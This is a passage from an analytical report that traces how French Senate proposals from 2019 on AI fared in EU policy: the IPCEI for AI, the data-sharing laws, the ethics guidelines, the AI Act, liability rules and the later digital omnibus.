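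The Commission replaced the 2014 criteria in November 2021. Since January 2022, a project must normally involve at least four member states, and all the others must have a genuine opportunity to join. Companies that receive aid must normally put in a significant amount of their own money. The new rules address the objection that a few large countries could use IPCEIs to benefit their own industries. They also make it harder to concentrate money, which was one of the rapporteurs' reasons for wanting an IPCEI.

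Governments nevertheless used the instrument increasingly often. By 2023 the Commission had approved six IPCEIs, according to a working paper from the Council of the EU. They covered 225 projects in 21 member states, with up to €26.7 billion of state aid and an expected €50 billion of private investment. The paper describes continuing difficulties with the instrument. To address them, the Commission and the member states set up the Joint European Forum for IPCEI, where they identify, design and monitor projects together.

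None of the six was for AI. The closest project was an IPCEI for cloud and edge computing, which the Commission approved on 5 December 2023. Edge computing processes data near the device that produces it, much as the small embedded AI that the rapporteurs admired would. France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain jointly notified the project, according to a Commission press release republished by IEU Monitoring (2023). They would provide up to €1.2 billion to 19 companies and expected €1.4 billion of private investment.

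That is less than €1.20 of private money for each public euro, compared with about €1.90 for the first six IPCEIs and €3.40 for microelectronics in 2018. These figures are forecasts and the technologies differ, but they are a reason for caution about expecting an AI project to match the rapporteurs' model.

The cloud project has not yet changed the market much either. In June 2026 a Commission report still listed five American companies as the EU's largest cloud providers, as McNeil (2026) reported in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*. This shows how far state aid alone is from creating a champion, though it does not prove that the project failed, since research takes time to reach customers.

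### An IPCEI for AI

Work on an AI project became visible only in 2024. In July, a working group of the Joint European Forum wrote *Technology preview #1* (JEF-IPCEI, 2024), a draft on shared, decentralised infrastructure for AI. The draft was non-binding and was meant to help governments decide whether the field was a suitable candidate. In November, the member states endorsed AI as one of four candidates, alongside advanced semiconductors, edge computing and circular advanced materials. The design phase had started by February 2025, according to the European Commission.

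Germany coordinates the project. MPUDT, the Croatian ministry responsible for digital transformation, describes the project's subject as specialised AI for industry that goes beyond large language models. The reasoning is that European manufacturers hold a lot of data that developers could use to train such models. This subject differs from the senators' four fields but is quite close to their picture of AI as a component of industrial machines. There is also a clearer case that it would improve competitiveness than there would have been for a project on public services.

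*IPCEI AI Value Chain* (2026), a paper from the Dutch enterprise agency RVO, describes the project as a complement to the EU's AI factories and gigafactories, which supply computing power, and to its Apply AI Strategy, which promotes the use of AI in particular sectors. The paper stresses that the member states are in charge and can combine their different national needs. That flexibility may attract more governments, but it also brings back the risk the witnesses described in 2019, that money would be scattered.

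National authorities then looked for companies to take part. Luxembourg published its call on 4 May 2026. Guichet.lu's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2026) lists technological sovereignty and a more resilient industry among its aims. In July the Austrian research promotion agency (FFG) still described the project as being in a design phase. FFG's *IPCEI AI EOI* (2026) lists 17 states in the design group, including France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Poland.

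By 16 September 2026 the number of participating states had risen to 19, and the Commission welcomed the creation and pre-notification of the first IPCEI for AI. Romania, absent from the July group, had joined, according to Income Magazine's *Comisia Europeană salută elaborarea primului proiect important de interes european comun*. Eleven of the 19 states were starting to pre-notify aid for their individual projects, Κωστάκη (2026) reported in *Το πρώτο Σημαντικό Έργο Κοινού Ευρωπαϊκού Ενδιαφέροντος για την AI*.

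According to *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026), more than €10 billion should go into the project. If that includes private money, it is somewhat more than the budget of the microelectronics project on which the senators based their demand. But AI investment has grown much faster than planned subsidies. At the summer 2026 exchange rate, €10 billion equals about two weeks of private AI investment in the United States in 2025.

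More than seven and a half years passed between the Senate's report and the project's pre-notification. The senators' direct influence on the project was probably small, since the French government made no firm promise in 2020 and Germany later took the lead. But they identified the right legal instrument long before governments agreed to use it for AI.

During pre-notification, governments discuss their plans with the Commission before submitting them formally. The Commission had apparently not approved the project by mid-November 2026. Until it does, the participating governments cannot pay any aid that requires its approval.

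## Data sharing and ethical rules, from proposals to EU law

The rapporteurs asked for more on state aid than the EU was ready to give, but they mostly endorsed the Commission's existing plans on data and ethics, where the EU later went much further than they had asked.

### Europe's data

Andrus Ansip, then the Commission's vice-president for the digital single market, called data "the raw material of AI". Gattolin and colleagues agreed and acknowledged that Europe was at a disadvantage. The large American platforms had built up a "war chest" of data from the billions of people, many of them European, who used search engines, social networks and online shops. China had 750 million internet users, and its authorities made their data available to Chinese companies.

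The rapporteurs replied that Europe had plenty of data of its own, with 500 million consumers, millions of companies, and large datasets on health, public administration, transport and connected devices. They argued that Europeans could compete if they opened this data to AI research. This is plausible for hospital and factory records, which the American platforms mostly did not hold, but less convincing for consumer data, much of which Europeans produced on American services.

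The rapporteurs expected two new EU laws to help data sharing: a regulation that stops member states from requiring companies to store non-personal data on their territory, and a revised directive on the reuse of public-sector information. They wrote that the GDPR would protect individuals by guaranteeing that data was exchanged with their consent. This oversimplifies the law, since consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. The other grounds matter for AI because developers can rarely ask everyone whose data they use for training.

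On this legal basis, the Commission planned common European data spaces in fields such as manufacturing, energy and health. Its most specific project was the bank of anonymised cancer images. Pooling images helps because a single hospital sees few cases of an unusual tumour. Gattolin told the committee he had hoped AI would help with rare diseases, but had learned that it would do better with common ones and would not beat a good doctor at spotting a rare one.

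On 22 January 2019, nine days before the committee's vote, EU negotiators also agreed on six kinds of "high-value" public data that others should be able to reuse:

- geospatial data;
- Earth observation and environmental data;
- weather data;
- statistics;
- data on companies and their owners;
- data on mobility.

The rapporteurs also pointed to the EU's satellite programmes, Copernicus for farming and climate and Galileo for guiding driverless vehicles.

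Anyone can use open data, so an American company can use European weather records as freely as a French one. Villani had asked whether European data should stay in the EU, and whether to limit access for companies that were not clearly European. The rapporteurs left these questions open and wrote only that the EU might have to be firmer in future.

### The data laws that followed

The EU adopted the directive on public-sector data in June 2019 and two broader laws later. The Data Governance Act of 2022 sets rules for neutral intermediaries that help organisations share data, and for "data altruism", the donation of data for the common good. The Data Act of 2023, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products, such as cars and industrial machines, a right to the data those products generate.

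Health data has taken longer. The regulation on the European Health Data Space came into force in March 2025, but researchers and companies won't have access to most kinds of data under it until 2029. The image bank has also been slow. In June 2025 the European Affairs Committee supported the "coming" creation of a European atlas of cancer images, according to the Sénat's review of its European positions for 2024–25. The atlas appears to be the bank's successor, and senators were still describing it as a future project more than six years after their report.

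In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package that would amend many digital laws at once. It would repeal the two laws that the rapporteurs had counted on, the free-flow regulation and the directive on public-sector data, along with the Data Governance Act, and move much of their content into the Data Act.

The package would also let a company that has to share data refuse to disclose trade secrets if there were a high risk of their leaking unlawfully to countries outside the EU or to entities those countries control. The Senate supported this in its *Résolution européenne sur la proposition de règlement du Parlement européen* (2026). The measure is much weaker than the one Villani had raised, because it lets companies withhold some data but does not require anyone to keep data in Europe.

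Ouzoulias had suggested another way to deal with foreign companies. He told the committee that Europe should use the GDPR as a tool against monopolies, and even as a protectionist one, against the American platforms and states such as China. He also wanted more resources for the data-protection authority CNIL, whose new president expected GDPR disputes to add 20–25% to its workload. But the GDPR is poorly suited to fighting monopolies, because it also binds small European companies, which find it harder to pay for lawyers. In 2022 the EU passed a separate law for the largest platforms, the Digital Markets Act. The Sénat considers the application of this law a success and cites fines of €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. These fines are evidence that the Commission enforces the law, but don't establish whether European companies now have better access to data.

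### What the rapporteurs wanted from AI ethics

The rapporteurs believed that society would not accept AI unless people trusted it, and that trust required clear principles. They took several positions:

- **Liability.** Machines cannot be liable. Their designers and manufacturers must be, as the roboticist Raja Chatila had argued at his hearing.
- **Vigilance along the chain.** A complex system has several makers, and a person it harms should not find that each of them blames the next. Every actor is a co-author of the result and must watch over it. The rapporteurs called this "a sort of precautionary principle in reverse".
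- **Traceability and audits.** Providers must make it possible for others to check their products and services. Nozha Boujemaa saw traceability as the one departure from regulation in advance, since it involves checks after the fact.
- **Explainability.** Developers could not always explain their systems' results, and the rapporteurs wanted a major effort on transparency. Gattolin said the point was to be able to reconstruct an algorithm, which is different from publishing it.
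- **Bias.** Developers must make sure that their data does not distort the results. Gattolin's example was Amazon's recruitment program, which preferred men because, he said, 80% of the company's employees were men.
- **Personal data.** The GDPR seemed sufficient for the time being, as Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin of the CNIL had told them.

Liability is the weakest part. The rapporteurs tied it to the gap between what an AI does and what it should do. One can measure that gap for a program that detects tumours, but hardly for one that answers any question. Making everyone in the chain answerable also leaves open who pays. Pellevat admitted in committee that he had once asked whether the developer of a drone or the company selling it would be liable for its error, and had received no answer. He thought it would probably be a mixture of the two.

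The rapporteurs also wanted to check AI providers' intentions. Such checks would catch few failures if, as Boujemaa had told them, much of what AI did was unintentional and came from a lack of technical mastery.

The rapporteurs supported EU guidelines and did not ask for an EU law on AI. In their plan, the guidelines would later become part of a worldwide legal framework, which Europe could build with Canada, Norway, Switzerland and perhaps the United States. They welcomed a Franco-Canadian plan for an international panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel. They also noted that the GDPR had influenced debate as far away as California.

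This plan is in tension with the rapporteurs' own remark, made about 5G, that whoever has a technology first sets its standards. If so, Europe had little chance of setting the world's rules for AI, because it was behind. The GDPR suggests another way to set them, since foreign companies comply with it to keep their European customers. But that works only with binding law, and the rapporteurs were asking for guidelines.

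### Advantage or handicap

The committee's members disagreed about how ethics would affect European industry. Jean Bizet, the chairman, said that Europe was behind in technology but ahead in ethics, and that this could give it an advantage later because of AI's harmful side effects. Benoît Huré agreed, and thought that being right too early was not always a handicap and that Europe's view would one day prevail in international bodies. Anne-Catherine Loisier argued that the EU would gain followers and markets if it set rules quickly, because many countries had none yet.

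André Reichardt was not sure that ethics was an asset. He thought it could be a handicap against China, which he said paid little attention to rules on data. Joëlle Garriaud-Maylam called ethics praiseworthy but said it might slow the economy. She added that Europeans were sometimes naive and suffered from rules they imposed on themselves.

Gattolin answered that the EU had decided to set ethical guidelines rather than rules, and that Europeans needed these limits to protect their personal data from China and the American platforms. The choice of guidelines reassured members who feared red tape, but it weakened the argument that ethics would give Europe an advantage, because voluntary guidelines do little to restrain foreign platforms. Neither side offered evidence of what ethical rules had cost or earned a company.

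The senators made their case to members of the German Bundesrat and the Polish Senate at a conference in Paris on 20 June 2019. According to the proceedings (Sénat, 2019), Bizet presented the report's main conclusion that the EU had put its laws on cybersecurity and data in order and now had to deploy AI on an industrial scale. He said that a European model could set European companies apart from Chinese and even American rivals, but would be credible only if backed by a real industry. Gattolin called a European ethics of AI indispensable, but warned against legislation so restrictive that it would hold back the economy.

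The German and Polish speakers were more willing to regulate. Till Steffen, who chaired the Bundesrat's legal affairs committee, wanted more transparency and clear responsibility for products on the market. He also complained that people were debating regulation but not ethics. The Polish senator Konstanty Radziwiłł said it had been a mistake to trust the market's invisible hand. He feared what insurers or employers might do with systems that predict people's health. Anthony Colombani of the French telecoms federation accepted that privacy rules would limit progress, but saw ethics as a condition for public acceptance of AI.

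### From guidelines to the AI Act

The expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019, a month after the Senate's resolution had endorsed them. The Senate had therefore backed a text that it knew only in draft. The guidelines have seven requirements:

- human oversight;
- technical robustness and safety;
- privacy and data governance;
- transparency;
- fairness;
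- social and environmental well-being;
- accountability.

They cover nearly everything on the rapporteurs' list, which is no surprise, since several of the senators' witnesses belonged to the group.

The guidelines were voluntary, but the Commission proposed a binding AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the EU adopted it on 13 June 2024. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets rules for the providers of general-purpose models. Its strictest duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, for example in recruitment or policing. They must keep records, document how the system works, examine training data for bias and allow for human oversight. The Act thus made law much of what the rapporteurs had wanted from voluntary guidelines, though mainly for high-risk systems.

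The Senate later changed its position. On 30 March 2023 its European Affairs Committee unanimously adopted a political opinion on the draft Act, according to a letter from the Sénat (2023) to the European Parliament. Gattolin and Pellevat, two of the four rapporteurs of 2019, were among the senators who proposed the opinion. They also signed the accompanying draft resolution, *Proposition de résolution européenne relative à la proposition de règlement* (Gattolin, Morin-Desailly and colleagues, 2023), which cites the 2019 report. The resolution became the Senate's position on 9 May, as *Résolution européenne relative à la proposition de règlement du Parlement européen* (Sénat, 2023).

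Four years after Gattolin had reassured his colleagues that there would be no rules, the Senate wanted binding ones as soon as possible. On several points it was stricter than the Commission. It asked for:

- specific duties for providers of general-purpose AI;
- checks of AI systems by third parties as a general practice;
- proof that providers had obtained their training data lawfully;
- a general ban on emotion recognition;
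- a longer high-risk list, including systems that set insurance premiums and social-media algorithms that promote divisive content.

Still worried about industry, the Senate also wanted a more precise definition of high-risk systems, so that companies would not do more than the law required. It asked for "regulatory sandboxes" in which companies could test products under supervision, exemptions for defence and national security, and more flexible rules for the police. A summary of the accompanying report, the Sénat's *Pour un déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle conforme aux valeurs européennes* (2023), presents the Act as a continuation of the earlier EU strategy. This is a fair description of the Act's aims, but it omits the change from voluntary principles to legal duties.

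The Commission européenne (2023) replied on 19 July, about two weeks late. It agreed that the OECD's definition of AI was a good basis. It saw no need for new rules on mass data collection by private companies, because data-protection law already covered this. On third-party checks, it only took note of the Senate's view.

The final Act matches the Senate's position on some of these points. It imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, defines AI much as the OECD does, and lists pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk. But most providers of high-risk systems outside product-safety law may assess their own compliance, and the ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools. The Senate's influence was probably modest, since member states had taken a position on general-purpose AI in December 2022, before the Senate adopted its resolution.

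### Who pays when AI causes harm

The Commission proposed an AI liability directive on 28 September 2022. It would have helped victims who had to prove fault by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume in some cases that the fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement.

The 2024 product liability directive remains in place, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for damage caused by defective products even if they were not at fault, and if several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. This is close to the rapporteurs' position that makers should be responsible for their machines and that victims should not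 face diluted responsibility.

The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination. An applicant rejected by a biased recruitment program, as in Gattolin's Amazon example, must therefore rely on other laws, and usually on national rules of proof. The withdrawn directive would have made some of those cases easier.

### The Senate defends the rules

By 2025 the Senate was more worried about weak enforcement than about excessive rules. In a resolution of 18 April 2025, it asked the Commission to be "intransigent" with the largest platforms. The Senate lists this resolution as one of five from that session that the EU followed very little or not at all.

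In May the European Affairs Committee examined the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary text that helps providers show that they comply with the Act. The third draft required only "reasonable efforts" to protect copyright in some areas, and the committee urged the Commission not to give in to the technology companies. The Commission replied that the code was voluntary and a compromise between different interests. It published the final version on 10 July 2025. Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

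The digital omnibus then proposed changes to the Act before all of it applied. On 7 May 2026 negotiators agreed to postpone the duties for some high-risk systems, which had been due to take effect in August. They also moved the requirement to mark AI-generated content from August to December 2026. The senators describe this as a six-month delay, but it is four months.

In its resolution of 19 June 2026, which again cites the 2019 report, the Senate accepted the delay for high-risk systems because fixed dates would give companies certainty, but regretted the delay for marking content. It welcomed less paperwork for small companies. It called the proposed changes to the GDPR, meant partly to help AI developers, too substantial and potentially dangerous. It opposed a narrower definition of personal data and a definition of scientific research broad enough to cover purely commercial work. The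 rapporteurs had considered the GDPR sufficient for AI in 2019.

The committee still supported industrial policy. Morin-Desailly and Daniel (2026) wrote in *Proposition de résolution européenne sur la proposition de règlement du Parlement européen* that the AI Act should become an international standard, as the GDPR had. But they warned that adding ever more EU regulations would fail without an industrial policy that included a preference for European suppliers in public contracts.

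### Whether the rules helped or hindered

EU rules on AI cannot explain why Europe initially fell behind in investment, because McKinsey's figures for the gap are from 2016, two years before the GDPR applied and eight before the AI Act entered into force. The rules could still have made it harder for Europe to catch up.

The best evidence that EU digital rules can hinder companies comes from the GDPR's effect on mobile apps. The economists Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel found in 2022 that the regulation had led about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear, and that launches of new ones fell by half. This partly supports Reichardt and Garriaud-Maylam, although apps are not AI models and some of the lost apps may have protected people's data poorly.

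It is too early to judge the AI Act. Its bans have applied only since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, and many of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Mistral's decision to join the code suggests that a European developer can operate under the rules for general-purpose models, but it does not show how much compliance costs.

There is even less evidence for the advantage Bizet described. The GDPR did become a model for other countries, as Huré had hoped European ethics would, but this has not made Europe the market leader. Morin-Desailly and Daniel acknowledged that the main AI systems in Europe were American and Chinese. In October 2025 Senator Vanina Paoli-Gagin revived Bizet's idea in her Sénat proposal on alignment. She argued that Europe could not win a race for raw performance, but could take the lead in making AI safe and understandable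 and then export its standards. Her argument is a forecast about an industry that she said was only beginning to emerge.

The Commission proposed an omnibus that would loosen the rules. The Sénat complained that it came without an impact assessment, so the EU was revising its AI law without an official estimate of what the changes would cost or save.
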